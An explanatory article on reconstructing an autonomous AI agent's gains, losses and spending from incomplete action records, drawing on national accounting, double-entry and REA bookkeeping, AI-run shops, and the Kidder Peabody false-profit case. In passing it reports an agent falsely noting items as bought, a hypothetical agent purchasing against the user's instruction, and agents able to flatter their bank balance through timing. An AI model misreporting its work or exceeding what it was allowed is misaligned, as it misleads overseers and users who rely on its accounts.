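# Working out what an autonomous agent gained, lost and spent when its action records are incomplete

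## What an agent's records show and what its overseer needs to know

An autonomous agent is a software system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, with little or no human approval of the individual steps. An agent can find a shirt, order it and pay for it, whereas a chatbot can suggest one and leave the decision to buy it to a person. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on their environment and the systems they connect to (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

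The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, runs the operations it specifies on other software and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the model and harness together as the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source standard for software monitoring, also requires an agent to plan and execute tasks in a self-directed way, and gives completing a financial transaction as an example.

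An agent's overseer, the person or firm that answers for it, seldom watches every step. The overseer has to work out what the agent gained, lost and spent from records such as card payments, trade confirmations and logged commands. These records are often incomplete, and even a full list of payments can mislead, because an agent can make things, use them up, ruin them or take on debts without paying anyone at that moment. Bookkeepers, tax investigators and trading desks faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and many of the available methods come from them.

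The problem is now practical because agents trade, write software and run businesses with little supervision. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put agents in charge of a shop in that city and a café in Stockholm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes lead agents that post job listings, interview applicants and make offers, while sub-agents handle procurement. People do the physical work but, according to the company, make none of the decisions. However, an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp the San Francisco agent's decisions. The same reporter found that by September 2026 the shop had $60,000 left of its initial $100,000. Some of the money had gone into goods that were still on the shelves, so the $40,000 drop in cash does not measure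 the shop's loss.

### The traces an agent leaves

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show what such records look like. An agent runs a T-shirt shop for its owner for a week. It buys blank shirts, pays a printer to print some of them and sells the printed ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar business, in which an agent designed and sold custom T-shirts and hats to the company's staff.

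The agent acts through tool calls. A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model, for instance one that places an order or looks up a price. A tool call is a request from the model to run one tool with particular inputs. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then produces its next step. Four lines from the shop's log might look like this:

```
Mon 09:14  call_01  place_order   {item: "blank shirt", qty: 100, total: 400}       -> accepted, $400 charged
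Tue 11:30  call_02  pay_invoice   {payee: "printer", job: "60 shirts", total: 150}  -> paid
Sat 17:05  call_03  record_sales  {item: "printed shirt", qty: 40, total: 480}      -> $480 received
Sat 17:20  call_04  send_message  {to: "owner", text: "Sold 40 shirts this week."}  -> delivered
```

Each line holds a time, an identifier for the call, the name of the tool, its inputs (or "arguments") and, after the arrow, the result. Real logs look similar. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* contains a sample tool call with an identifier, a tool name (a weather look-up) and a single argument, the location Paris. The document recommends that software record how many tokens (the fragments of text by which AI providers measure and bill their service) each request used. Recording the messages is optional, so a log can follow the convention and show the size of a conversation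 but none of its content.

An action record is any stored evidence of something the agent did, such as a logged tool call, a trade ticket or a line on a bank statement. One action may leave several records. Monday's purchase appears in the shop's log as an order for 100 blank shirts, and on the bank statement as a $400 debit that doesn't identify the goods. A trajectory is a fuller record of one agent run, containing its inputs, messages, tool calls and their results in order. Anthropic calls this a "transcript" or "trace" and includes the model's reasoning.

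On a long run, even the agent works from less than its full trajectory. When Anthropic first let a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in 2025, it gave the model a tool for keeping notes on things like current balances and projected cash flow, because the complete history would have overwhelmed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. An overseer can use such notes too, but their quality depends on the agent that wrote them.

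The fourth line of the shop's log has the same weakness. It records a self-report, the agent's own statement of what it did or achieved, rather than a movement of money or shirts, and it proves only that the agent sent a message. Such statements are sometimes wrong. Lichtenberg recounts a trial in which journalists sent a purchasing agent dozens of requests at once. The agent lost track of several orders, noted items as procured when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. An overseer who read the notes a day earlier would have believed that the goods were on their way.

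### Flows and positions

The shop opens the week with $1,000 in cash and 50 blank shirts that cost $4 each. During the week the agent buys 100 more blanks for $400, pays $150 to have 60 shirts printed and sells 40 printed shirts for $480. An overseer who has only the payment lines can add them up:

−$400 − $150 + $480 = −$70

The arithmetic is correct, and the shop's cash has indeed fallen by $70. It does not follow that the shop lost $70.

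A position is everything an agent holds and owes at one moment, in quantities and in value. A flow is anything that changes a position between two moments. National accountants use the same distinction. The UN Statistics Division's draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international manual for measuring economies, defines stocks and positions as levels at a point in time and requires flows to capture every change in economic value between two such points.

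"Every change" covers far more than payments. The Banco de España glossary entry *Flows* lists the creation, transformation, exchange, transfer and extinction of economic value. Several of these happen in the shop. A sale exchanges shirts for cash. Printing transforms blank shirts into printed ones, which is a separate flow from the $150 payment for the printing. Damage extinguishes value without any payment.

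Set side by side, the shop's two positions look like this:

| | Start of the week | End of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,000 | $930 |
| Blank shirts | 50 | 80 |
| Printed shirts | 0 | 20 |
| Unpaid computing bill | $0 | $30 |

The payment log accounts for only the first row. It doesn't record the 80 blanks and 20 printed shirts that the shop still owns, or the 10 blanks that got wet in the storeroom and were thrown away. Nobody paid for the damage and the agent called no tool, so the loss left no action record. Similarly, fresh tomatoes kept spoiling too fast at the Stockholm café, according to an Andon Labs passage reproduced in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The café's payment records would show the purchase of the tomatoes but not their spoilage.

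The computing bill is missing because the shop has used $30 worth of the AI provider's service but has not yet paid for it. A log of payments will show the $30 next week, as if it were a cost of next week's business. Accountants avoid this by recording on an accrual basis. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions* explains this as recording flows when economic value is created, transformed, exchanged, transferred or extinguished, and not necessarily when cash is paid. On that basis, the $30 is a cost of the week in which the agent ran.

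With these items included and each shirt valued at what the shop paid for it and for any printing, the shop is $150 better off than at the start of the week. The payment total was negative, and its size was also wrong.

### Four questions put to one log

The trouble arises partly because overseers use the same log to find out what the agent did, what it spent, what it achieved and what changed overall. In the shop, these four questions have different answers, and a record that is enough to answer one may be nearly useless for another.

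The trajectory is the natural evidence of what the agent did. It shows that the agent ordered 100 blanks, paid a printer and recorded 40 sales. The overseer usually also wants to know whether the agent had permission, which can be hard to establish even when each record is accurate. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in these records ties the charge to the task. Luitel proposes a shared reference number that is passed along with the task through every company's system and bound to a signed record of what the user allowed.

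For the shop, the agent's spending is nearly the easiest of the four to work out. It made $550 in payments, or $580 with the computing bill. Computing is easy to overlook because the bill may go to the owner instead of the account from which the agent buys shirts, but it can be large. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports research in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, with most of the cost coming from the text the model read rather than the text it wrote. At the Stockholm café, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found in November that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the agent's token costs matched or exceeded the takings.

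Spending is also a poor measure of loss. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) gives three figures for the café's first weeks: an original budget of more than $21,000, less than $5,000 of it remaining, and sales of more than $5,700. Much of the money went on one-time setup costs. If some of that bought equipment, the café still has it, but money spent on permits or fees may have left nothing to resell. The total spent is also unclear. It was more than $16,000 if the sales revenue was kept separate from the budget, and more than $21,700 if it was added to the budget.

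Achievement can only be judged against a goal, and the goal may not be in the log. An agent that sells 40 shirts has succeeded if the owner asked for 40 sales, but failed if the owner wanted all 60 printed shirts sold by Saturday. Evidence of the outcome has to come from the world, not from the agent's closing message. In an example from an Anthropic guide, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a statement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking the end state can still misjudge the agent if the desired end state was poorly described. In a simulated booking task from the same guide, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the test as written, although its solution served the user better than the expected one.

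The last of the four, what changed overall, is the net effect, or the change in position over the period. It includes everything the goal did not mention, such as the wet shirts and the unpaid bill, and a list of actions alone cannot supply it. This limits what better record-keeping can do. Luitel explains that the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. The shop's agent could comply fully and its log would still have no entry for the 10 ruined blanks, because ruining them was not an action it took, so somebody would still have to count the shirts.

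Counting stock doesn't establish what it is worth. Willison reproduces another episode, in which the agent at the Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove during its first week of buying stock. The payment record and a stock list would both be accurate, and valued at cost, the eggs would be worth what the café paid. But to a café that cannot cook them, they may be worth close to nothing. The shop's $150 is likewise correct only if a shirt is worth what the shop paid for it.

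## The equation that links opening and closing positions

The shop's gain of $150 is its closing position minus its opening position. Subtraction gives the size of the change but not its causes. To find the causes or check the figure, an overseer has to account for everything that happened between the two positions.

National accountants do this with an identity. Van de Ven (2022), in *What’s New in the New System of National Accounts*, states it in one line: for each item on a balance sheet, the change equals transactions, plus holding gains or losses, plus other changes in volume. It also holds for net worth, the value of all assets minus the value of all debts. In plainer terms, and with one more term for whatever nobody can account for, the balance equation is:

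```
closing position = opening position
                 + transactions
                 + other changes in quantity
                 + changes in price
                 + unexplained difference
```

### Why the terms add up

Suppose an agent trades shares in one company. A share that it holds throughout the period changes in value by the closing price minus the opening price. For a share bought during the period, the purchase price takes the place of the opening price. For a share sold during the period, the sale price takes the place of the closing price. Accountants call all of these changes holding gains and count losses as negative gains. For every share, then:

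opening value + purchase cost − sale proceeds + holding gain = closing value

A share that the agent has not yet bought, or has already sold, counts as zero. Summing over all the shares gives the balance equation with two of its terms, transactions and changes in price. Shares that arrive or leave in other ways, such as theft, require a third term, other changes in quantity. Summing over everything the agent holds, with debts as negative amounts, gives the equation for the whole position.

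The UN Statistics Division's *Other changes in assets and liabilities accounts*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), gives a worked example. A corporation starts with 100 units worth 20 each, or 2,000 in total. It buys 15 more at 22, for 330, and later sells 15 at 25, for 375. It ends with 100 units worth 2,500 in total. Transactions come to 330 − 375 = −45 and holding gains to 545, so 2,000 − 45 + 545 = 2,500. The transactions figure is negative because this account covers only the units, and the 45 that the corporation made on its trades has moved into cash.

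An overseer who had only the two balance sheets would find 100 units at both dates and put the gain at 500. That figure would leave out the other 45 of gain, which the corporation had already turned into cash. An overseer of an agent that trades therefore needs the price and quantity of each trade as well as the two positions.

### What belongs under each term

A transaction is an interaction between two parties by mutual agreement, or an action within one party that accountants find useful to treat in the same way, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*. The shop's purchases and sales are plainly transactions. Barter is one too, so if the agent gave the printer ten shirts instead of money, an accountant would estimate their value and enter it. Using up materials in production counts as an action within one party, which brings printing under this heading.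 (Recording such conversions correctly takes some care, and the next section deals with it.)

A log may not show that a payment lacked mutual agreement. If a thief spends $200 with the agent's card details, the bank statement lists an ordinary payment, but there was no mutual agreement, so the loss belongs under other changes in quantity. A seizure of assets without full compensation belongs there too, but repossession by a lender is a transaction because the loan agreement provided for it.

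Each entry under other changes in quantity, which the SNA calls "other changes in the volume of assets and liabilities", should correspond to an identifiable event, so the category should not be used for unexplained differences. Some of these events are appearances, in which an asset enters the books without being bought or produced. The United Nations describes the 2025 SNA as keeping the basic framework of the 2008 edition while covering newer parts of the economy. Crypto assets are one example. If an agent issues a crypto token that is nobody's debt, the token is an appearance in the accounts of whichever party first holds it.

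Assets can also disappear without a transaction. If a customer takes shirts on credit and then goes bankrupt, the shop loses its claim on the customer. If the agent had instead agreed to cancel the debt, that would have been a transaction. The shop would lose the same amount in both cases, but only the cancellation would be the agent's decision, so an overseer has good reason to distinguish them.

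Catastrophic losses come from large, distinct events such as earthquakes, wars and major toxic spills. A hurricane that destroyed an agent's warehouse would qualify. Financial assets can also be lost this way if a disaster destroys the only proof of who owns them. An agent that deleted the only copy of a crypto wallet's key would cause a similar loss on a smaller scale.

Everyday damage is harder to classify. The UN Statistics Division puts losses of stock under other changes in quantity only if they are large and irregular, such as those from a fire or robbery. Regular losses, even very large ones, count as transactions because they are a normal cost of holding stock. The tomatoes that kept spoiling at the Stockholm café therefore belong with transactions. One week is too short to show whether the shop's ten wet blanks were an accident or the start of a pattern. The reconciliation below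 treats them as an accident, but treating them as routine would only move $40 from one term to another and leave the total unchanged.

Reclassification moves an asset from one heading to another. If the agent set aside five printed shirts as staff uniforms, the number of shirts for sale would fall by five although the shop had lost nothing. The European Commission's *Balance sheets*, part of the EU's accounting rules, gives an example with loans. A lender starts with loans of 1,000, lends another 200, writes off 90 and ends with 1,110. During the same period, loans worth 50 move from "performing" to "non-performing", the label for loans with repayment problems. This move lowers the performing row by 50 and raises the non-performing row by 50, leaving the total unchanged, so an overseer who looked only at the performing row could mistake it for a loss.

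Changes in price cover gains and losses that come from holding something without transforming it. They affect debts as well as assets. An agent that owes a supplier €100, for example, loses dollars when the euro rises. A loss of value caused by a fall in quality counts as a change in quantity, not price. If the ten wet blanks had dried with stains and lost half their value, the $20 would still be a change in quantity. Over longer periods, inflation makes holding gains harder to interpret. If prices in general rose by 3% in a year, $1,000 in cash would have a holding gain of zero in money terms and a loss of $30 in purchasing power.

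The SNA's identity has no term for an unexplained difference, because in principle the other terms account for everything. But in practice, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Balance sheet*, statisticians arrive at the positions and the flows independently and then have to reconcile them. Statistics on countries' international payments have an official line for a related gap. The IMF has renamed this line from "net errors and omissions" to "statistical discrepancy". The Banco de España defines it as the difference between total credits and total debits, and says it arises because it is impossible to capture exact information on every transaction.

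The UN Statistics Division allows one term to be calculated from the others, since any four of the five elements in its identity give the fifth. Doing this removes the unexplained difference, but the equation then balances automatically and can no longer be used to check the records. For example, an overseer who labels every missing shirt "spoilage" cannot use the equation to detect theft.

### Double entry and its blind spots

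Bookkeepers have their own check on whether records are complete. Van de Ven dates the first manual on double-entry accounting, by Luca Pacioli, to 1494. Double entry records each transaction as at least two entries, a debit and a credit of equal size. A debit increases an asset or reduces a debt, and a credit does the reverse. When the shop buys $400 of blanks, its bookkeeper debits blanks and credits cash by that amount. The shop's net worth stays the same, since it has swapped one asset for another.

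A loss without a transaction also has two entries, and the second is to net worth. The ten ruined blanks reduce the stock of blanks by $40 and net worth by $40. As long as every event has both entries, total debits equal total credits, and assets equal debts plus net worth.

This catches one-sided entries. Suppose the agent's accounting tool records the $400 leaving the bank and then crashes before it adds the shirts. Credits exceed debits by $400, and any accounting program will flag the mismatch.

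Checking that debits equal credits doesn't catch an event that nobody entered. If no one records the wet blanks, the books show 90 blanks instead of 80 and still balance. The check also misses an event entered with the same error on both sides. If the agent types $40 instead of $400 for Monday's purchase, cash is overstated by $360 and the value of the blanks is understated by $360, so debits still equal credits. An invented sale would also balance if the agent invented a matching receipt.

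National accountants also compare the books of the two parties to a transaction. The supplier's accounts should contain a sale of $400 to match the shop's purchase of $400. Each party makes two entries, so one purchase produces four, and the UN Statistics Division calls the system quadruple-entry bookkeeping. An overseer who obtained the supplier's invoice or the bank statement would find the $40 error, but would still miss the wet blanks because no other party was involved.

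### Debts and payments that fall in different weeks

On an accrual basis, the shop's $30 computing bill has already reduced this week's net worth. Paying it next week will reduce cash and debt by $30 each, so net worth will not change. An overseer who counts both the bill and the payment as costs counts the same $30 twice.

Customers can create similar gaps. If a customer takes ten printed shirts on Saturday and pays the $120 on Monday, the shop is owed $120 over the weekend. If the customer instead pays on Saturday for shirts to be delivered the following week, the shop's cash and what it owes both rise by $120, so it has gained nothing yet. Overseers therefore have a reason not to judge an agent by its bank balance, which the agent can increase by collecting payment for advance orders and delaying its bills.

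The SNA generally leaves out of the position any contingent liability, meaning an obligation to pay only if a specified condition is met. If the agent promises one customer a refund should a shirt shrink, no debt exists until the shirt shrinks. The SNA makes an exception for standardized guarantees, which are so numerous that statisticians can estimate the share likely to be called and treat it as a debt. By the same reasoning, if the agent made the refund promise to thousands of customers, it would have taken on a cost that its overseer ought to estimate.

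### The shop's week, reconciled

The following table applies double entry to the shop. It values each blank at its $4 cost and each printed shirt at $6.50, which is $4 for the blank plus $2.50 for the printing.

| | Opening | Buy 100 blanks | Print 60 | Sell 40 | Ruin 10 blanks | Use computing | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1,000 | −400 | −150 | +480 | | | 930 |
| Blank shirts | 200 | +400 | −240 | | −40 | | 320 |
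| Printed shirts | 0 | | +390 | −260 | | | 130 |
| Computing bill | 0 | | | | | −30 | −30 |
| **Net worth** | **1,200** | **0** | **0** | **+220** | **−40** | **−30** | **1,350** |

Cash falls by $70 and net worth rises by $150. Neither buying nor printing changes net worth measured at cost, because the shop values what it receives at exactly what it gave up. The gain comes entirely from the sale, in which shirts that cost $260 brought in $480.

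The same result can be calculated without the closing position. Sales of $480, minus $260 for the shirts sold, $40 for the ruined blanks and $30 for computing, leave $150. The two calculations agree only because someone recorded the ruined blanks. Without that entry, the books would show a closing net worth of $1,390 while a count of the storeroom would give $1,350, leaving $40 unexplained.

So far, prices have not moved. If the price of a blank falls from $4 to $3 on Saturday evening, after the last sale, the closing position falls by $100, because the shop still has 80 blanks and 20 printed shirts, each made from one blank.

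| | At cost | After the price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Transactions | +190 | +190 |
| Other changes in quantity | −40 | −40 |
| Changes in price | 0 | −100 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | 0 |
| Closing position | 1,350 | 1,250 |

Transactions contribute $190, which is the $220 margin on the sale minus the $30 spent on computing. The shop earned the margin by printing and selling shirts, not by waiting for their price to rise, so it is not a holding gain.

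The week's result depends on what the overseer counts. The shop is down $70 if the overseer counts only payments, up $150 if stock, damage and debts are included, and up $50 if the price fall is included as well.

The timing of the price fall affects the individual terms but not their total. If the price had fallen on Wednesday, before the damage and the sales, the shop would have lost $150 on the 150 shirts it held. The ruined blanks would have cost only $30, and the margin on the sale would have been $260, because the books would have valued each shirt sold at $1 less. After $30 for computing, the gain would still have been $50. An overseer who knows the two positions but not the dates can get the total right and still misjudge how much of it came from selling well.

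### When transactions give the wrong sign

Transactions can also have the opposite sign to the change in a position in official statistics. The US net international investment position is the value of US residents' financial assets abroad minus what they owe to foreign residents. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), the US agency that compiles it, presented the third quarter of 2025 as a balance equation. The position opened at −$26,158.0 billion, transactions lowered it by $386.1 billion, other changes lowered it by $1,069.8 billion, and it closed at −$27,614.0 billion. In this case transactions had the same sign as the overall change but accounted for only about a quarter of it.

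Two quarters later, transactions alone did not even give the right sign for the change in the US net position. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (2026) puts net financial transactions at −$209.0 billion, which means the country borrowed from abroad on balance. Yet its net position improved by about $600 billion, from −$21.87 trillion to −$21.27 trillion. The largest single reason was price changes that cut the value of US liabilities by $1.18 trillion.

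The same release revised the position at the end of 2025 from −$27.54 trillion to −$21.87 trillion. This revision was more than nine times as large as the following quarter's actual change. It came from new source data and methods, including a different way of estimating the market value of foreign direct investment in the United States. Comparing the old December figure with the new March figure would show an improvement of $6.27 trillion, most of it due to the revision.

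The UN Statistics Division's *Introduction* to the SNA states that flows explain the whole difference between two positions only if the accountant values positions and flows consistently. The shop's overseer would break this condition by valuing Monday's shirts at cost and Saturday's at their selling price. If the valuation method has to change, the opening position needs revaluing by the new method as well.

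### When adding up payments is enough

A list of payments sometimes gives the right answer. The change in net worth equals the total of payments, plus the change in the value of the stock, plus the change in what others owe the shop, minus the change in what the shop owes. With the stock valued at cost, the change in net worth is −70 + 250 + 0 − 30 = 150. After the price fall, it is −70 + 150 + 0 − 30 = 50.

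If the list is complete, its total equals the net effect when the agent ends with the same stock it started with, nobody owes anything at either date, and the prices of its holdings have not changed. An agent that resold concert tickets could meet these conditions by selling every ticket on the day it bought it and paying in advance for each day's computing. The total can also be right by chance, for example if stock and debts both rise by $30, but the overseer would have to check both to know.

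Waiting until the business closes is another way to meet the conditions. If the owner closed the shop, sold the remaining shirts and paid the computing bill, only cash would be left. If the business had also started with only cash, the payments over its whole life would add up to its net effect, even though the payments for any single week might be misleading. The overseer would still have to leave out money that the owner put in or took out. Counting a $500 top-up on Wednesday would turn the shop's −$70 into +$430 with no extra sales.

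## Actions that create, destroy or convert assets

The shop's purchases and sales each have a counterparty, a price and a payment, so they fit into a list of exchanges. Suppose an overseer keeps only such a list. The shop starts with 50 blank shirts, buys 100 more and sells 40 printed ones. According to the list, it now has 150 blanks and has sold 40 printed shirts that it never owned. The list also shows a $150 payment to a printer but doesn't connect it to the shirts.

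The list leaves out the printing of 60 blanks and the loss of the ten wet ones because neither had a buyer or a price. A single event like these can change many assets. A baker uses up eggs, flour, sugar and butter to make one batch of cookies, and an agent can delete thousands of records with one command.

An overseer could fit printing into the list by recording it as a sale of 60 blanks and a purchase of 60 printed shirts. But both invented trades would need prices, and if the prices didn't match, the books would show a profit or loss that nobody had made. A mistake of this kind at the New York brokerage Kidder, Peabody & Co. produced $338.7 million of false profit in less than three years.

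### Resources, events and agents

In 1982 William McCarthy, an accounting professor at Michigan State University, published the resources-events-agents (REA) model, which stores a description of each event in a database instead of starting from debits and credits. Andrews (2026) explains in *William McCarthy named to Accounting Hall of Fame* that the software works out debits and credits later from the stored events, so the firm can still produce ordinary financial statements. The business software Workday is the best-known system whose design the model influenced.

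*The REA Accounting Model as an Accounting and Economic Ontology* (McCarthy, Geerts and Gal, 2019) defines resources, events and agents, the three parts of the REA model. A resource is scarce, useful and under somebody's control. An event is a change in resources through production, exchange, consumption or distribution. An agent, in this model, is a party who has the power to use or dispose of resources, or who is responsible for subordinates who do.

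The shop's AI agent has that power in practice, but agents in the model are people or organizational units, such as companies and departments. The model does link superiors to subordinates, so an overseer could adapt it by recording the software as the party that acted and the owner as the party responsible.

McCarthy and colleagues use a small cookie company to show how the REA model differs from ordinary bookkeeping. The company buys ingredients four times in its first days, and its raw-materials account shows a total of $390.16. Someone who wanted to know whether the company could bake the next day would need the REA database, which lists 12 dozen eggs, 20 bags of sugar, nine bags of flour, four bags of walnuts and two packages of butter.

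The database also links each event to the payment for it. The company bought four dozen eggs for $20.60 on July 3 and paid for them on July 5. A link known in the model as "duality" connects the increase in eggs to the decrease in cash, so an overseer can start from either one and find the other.

The 1982 version handled exchanges well but also treated manufacturing as a series of exchanges, as if each department were a separate firm trading with the next. In the shop, the storeroom would "sell" blanks to a printing department and "buy" them back printed, at prices someone would have to make up. From the early 1990s, Geerts and McCarthy developed a separate pattern for conversions, actions that use up some assets and produce others. This pattern needs no outside party or price. Laurier, Bernaert and Poels later combined McCarthy's exchange model with Hruby's conversion model, so that one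 scheme could cover dealings between firms and processes within them.

The conversion pattern distinguishes between consuming a resource and using it. Printing consumes a blank but only uses the printing press, which is still there for the next job. A third kind of link, "produce", adds the product to the records.

### A conversion entry and its recipe

Because the shop hires an outside printer, printing involves both an exchange and a conversion. The shop exchanges $150 for 60 printing jobs. It then combines those jobs with 60 blanks to get 60 printed shirts. The agent's log already records the exchange, as call_02. The conversion needs an entry of its own:

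```
conversion_01   responsible: shop agent
  consumed      60 blank shirts
  consumed      60 printing jobs     (bought for $150, see call_02)
  produced      60 printed shirts
  recipe        1 blank shirt + $2.50 of printing  ->  1 printed shirt
```

The last line is the recipe, which manufacturers call a bill of materials. It lists how much of each input one unit of output requires. With blanks at $4, the recipe gives the $6.50 cost of a printed shirt, but the quantities in the entry don't depend on the price of a blank.

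The overseer can also use a recipe to predict that 60 blanks should come back as 60 printed shirts. If only 57 came back, the printer would have spoiled three, and the shop would have lost $19.50 at cost. The overseer could not see this loss in the log, because the "60 shirts" in call_02 is the number the agent paid to have printed. The entry should therefore contain the number of shirts that somebody counted when they came back. If the agent calculates the number from the recipe instead, the entry will match the recipe even when shirts are missing.

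A conversion can take days, and an overseer may count the stock partway through. If the printer had finished 25 shirts by then, the shop would own 25 printed shirts and 35 blanks that were not in its storeroom. Accountants usually list such goods as an asset called work in process. McCarthy and colleagues instead treat this balance as a property of an unfinished event. An overseer who follows them has to check for unfinished conversions before concluding that 60 shirts are missing.

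Some inputs are hard to match to a product. McCarthy and colleagues describe how factories check labor by comparing the hours workers spend on the premises with the hours they record on individual jobs, which should be equal. The same check would work for an agent's computing. If the shop's agent logged $24 of computing against tasks and the provider's bill came to $30, the overseer would know that $6 went to something unrecorded.

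### Counting before pricing

A quantity ledger is a running count of one type of asset, kept in units such as shirts, barrels or bonds. For the shop's week, the ledgers for the two types of shirt look like this:

| | Blank shirts | Printed shirts | All shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Bought | +100 | | +100 |
| Printed | −60 | +60 | 0 |
| Sold | | −40 | −40 |
| Ruined | −10 | | −10 |
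| Closing count | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The table contains no prices, so changes in the price of blanks and disagreements over what a printed shirt is worth cannot affect it. The balance equation holds for each column without the term for price changes.

The right-hand column provides a conservation check. Printing changes the type of a shirt but not the number of shirts, so the shop's final count must equal its starting count, plus the shirts it bought, minus those it sold or ruined. This check works even if nobody knows how many shirts the printer printed.

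The separate columns help locate an error. Suppose the agent records 55 shirts printed instead of 60. The ledger will then show 85 blanks and 15 printed shirts, while a count gives 80 and 20. One column is five too high and the other five too low, which suggests a mistake in recording a conversion. If five blanks had been stolen instead, the printed shirts would match the ledger and the total count would be five below it.

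A quantity ledger also shouldn't fall below zero, because nobody can hand over more shirts than exist. A negative balance proves that an entry is missing or false. The overseer who kept only a list of exchanges would have seen this at once, because the balance of printed shirts would have been −40.

### Kidder Peabody's imaginary profits

Kidder, a subsidiary of General Electric, hired Joseph Jett as a bond trader in July 1991. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives its main account of what followed in its opinion *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004). Jett traded poorly in the first months and received a bonus of only $5,000 for 1991. Two years later the bonus was $9.3 million, and Kidder named Jett its "Man of the Year".

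The profits behind that bonus came from conversions. A US Treasury bond typically pays interest every six months and returns its principal at the end. Dealers can have a bond split into securities called strips, each a claim to one of those payments, and can have a full set of strips reassembled into a bond. In the terms of the shop, the recipe for a 30-year bond was one bond for up to 61 strips, 60 for the interest and one for the principal. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which ran the program, charged a small processing fee for either operation. No other money changed hands, and what the dealer received was worth essentially the same as what it gave up.

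Kidder's trading software had no entry for a conversion. It treated reassembling a bond as selling strips and buying a bond, and splitting a bond as the reverse. According to *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), an earlier decision by an SEC administrative law judge, traders entered no price or counterparty for these swaps because there were none. The software supplied its own prices. It also accepted future settlement dates, although the Federal Reserve took no advance instructions and completed swaps within about a day.

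In a hypothetical swap, a set of strips and the bond it would make are each worth $1,000 today. The bond has just paid interest and earns 7.3% a year, or $0.20 a day. Interest rates don't change. A trader enters an instruction to swap the strips for the bond in five days.

The software records the bond as bought at today's price of $1,000. It prices the strips for the settlement date by adding the interest the bond will earn by then, and records them as sold for $1,001. The trader's screen shows a $1 profit. Each day after that, the software compares the $1,001 with the strips' current market price. Strips pay nothing until they mature, so their price rises as interest builds up, and the profit shrinks. The bond's quoted price excludes interest and stays at $1,000.

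| Day | Recorded sale price of strips | Market price of strips | Profit or loss reported that day | Profit remaining | Sets actually swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,001.00 | $1,000.00 | +$1.00 | $1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | $1,001.00 | $1,000.20 | −$0.20 | $0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | $1,001.00 | $1,000.40 | −$0.20 | $0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | $1,001.00 | $1,000.60 | −$0.20 | $0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | $1,001.00 | $1,000.80 | −$0.20 | $0.20 | 0 |
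| 5 | $1,001.00 | $1,001.00 | −$0.20 | $0.00 | 1 |

The profit is gone by settlement, so a single swap has little lasting effect on the books. To keep showing a profit, the trader has to enter another swap before the profit from the first one disappears. If the trader enters one such swap every day, the total profit rises to $3 by day 4 and stays there, because from day 5 each new $1 only replaces the $1 that the earlier swaps lose. To report more profit, the trader needs swaps that are larger, run for longer or involve bonds with higher interest.

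Jett used all of these. At first the software allowed settlement at most five business days ahead. An upgrade in November 1992 removed the limit, and that month someone entered a swap for settlement 203 days ahead. At the interest rate in the example, a swap of $100 million for settlement in 90 days would show a profit of $1.8 million on the first day. New swaps at Kidder rose from about $2 billion in December 1991 to $664 billion in March 1994. *Lessons From The Kidder-Jett Debacle of 1994* (Falkenstein, 2003) concludes that a steep rise in trading volume is itself a reason to re-examine how a business makes its money.

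Before a forward swap settled, a trader could cancel it by entering the opposite swap for the same bond, amount and date. From September 1993 to March 1994, traders cancelled between 92% and 97% of the forward swaps this way.

Jett could also keep the profit from fading for a while. The SEC's enforcement staff showed that he repeatedly entered a long-dated swap of strips into a bond, followed by a short-dated swap of the same bond back into strips. With the figures above, a 90-day swap would show a profit of $18 and a seven-day swap in the other direction a loss of $1.40. The two would cancel out in Jett's recorded holdings but leave a profit of $16.60. That profit would stay the same all week, because the second swap would regain each day what the first one lost.

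The SEC separated the profit that the desk reported into the part that came from swaps and the part that came from real trading and interest:

| | Reported profit | Illusory profit from swaps | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $32.5 million | $40.4 million | about −$8 million |
| 1993 | $150.7 million | $198.2 million | −$47.5 million |
| July 1991 to March 1994 | $264 million | $338.7 million | −$74.7 million |

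Jett tended to enter more swaps when his real trading went badly and fewer when it went well. The false profits from the swaps offset the real losses, so the total looked like steady success.

### What a count of strips would have shown

By the end of July 1993, Kidder had open instructions to deliver more of one strip than existed. The strip was the principal of a bond paying 11.75%. The law judge compared the swaps open at each month-end with the Treasury's figures for the number of these strips outstanding worldwide. From July 1993 to March 1994, Kidder's instructions required as many as 3.8 times that number. Anyone who added up the open instructions for each type of strip and looked up the Treasury's total would have known that the swaps could not all take place, even without knowing any prices or how the software calculated a profit.

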